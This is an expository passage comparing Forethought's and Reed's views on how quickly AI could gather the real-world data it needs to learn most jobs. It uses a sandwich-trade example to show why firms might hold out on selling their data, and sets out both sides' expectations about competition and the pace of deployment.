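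Forethought and Reed disagree less than they seem to about what happens next. Both think AI would need real-world data to learn most jobs, but Forethought expects that collecting it would be quick. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would supply more than 300 years of experience. Reed accepts that laboratories might hire people to do this, or even build their own factories, but thinks this would still involve the same slow and expensive contact with the economy.

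Much then depends on whether companies will share what they know. A developer could offer more than a company's data earns now, or promise that a model trained on it would work for that company alone. But Forethought gives an example in which a deal fails although everyone could gain. Three firms in the sandwich trade earn $1 each. If all of them sell their data, the trade earns $9, or $3 each. If one holds out, the trade earns $5, and that firm takes $4 because it has something nobody else can supply. The two that sold are left with $1 between them, less than they had before. Each firm would therefore rather be the one that refuses.

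Forethought expects competition to end most such refusals, because a firm that adopts AI puts pressure on its rivals. It guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Reed expects deployment to be long and laborious, industry by industry, with the owners of data having more power than they realise.
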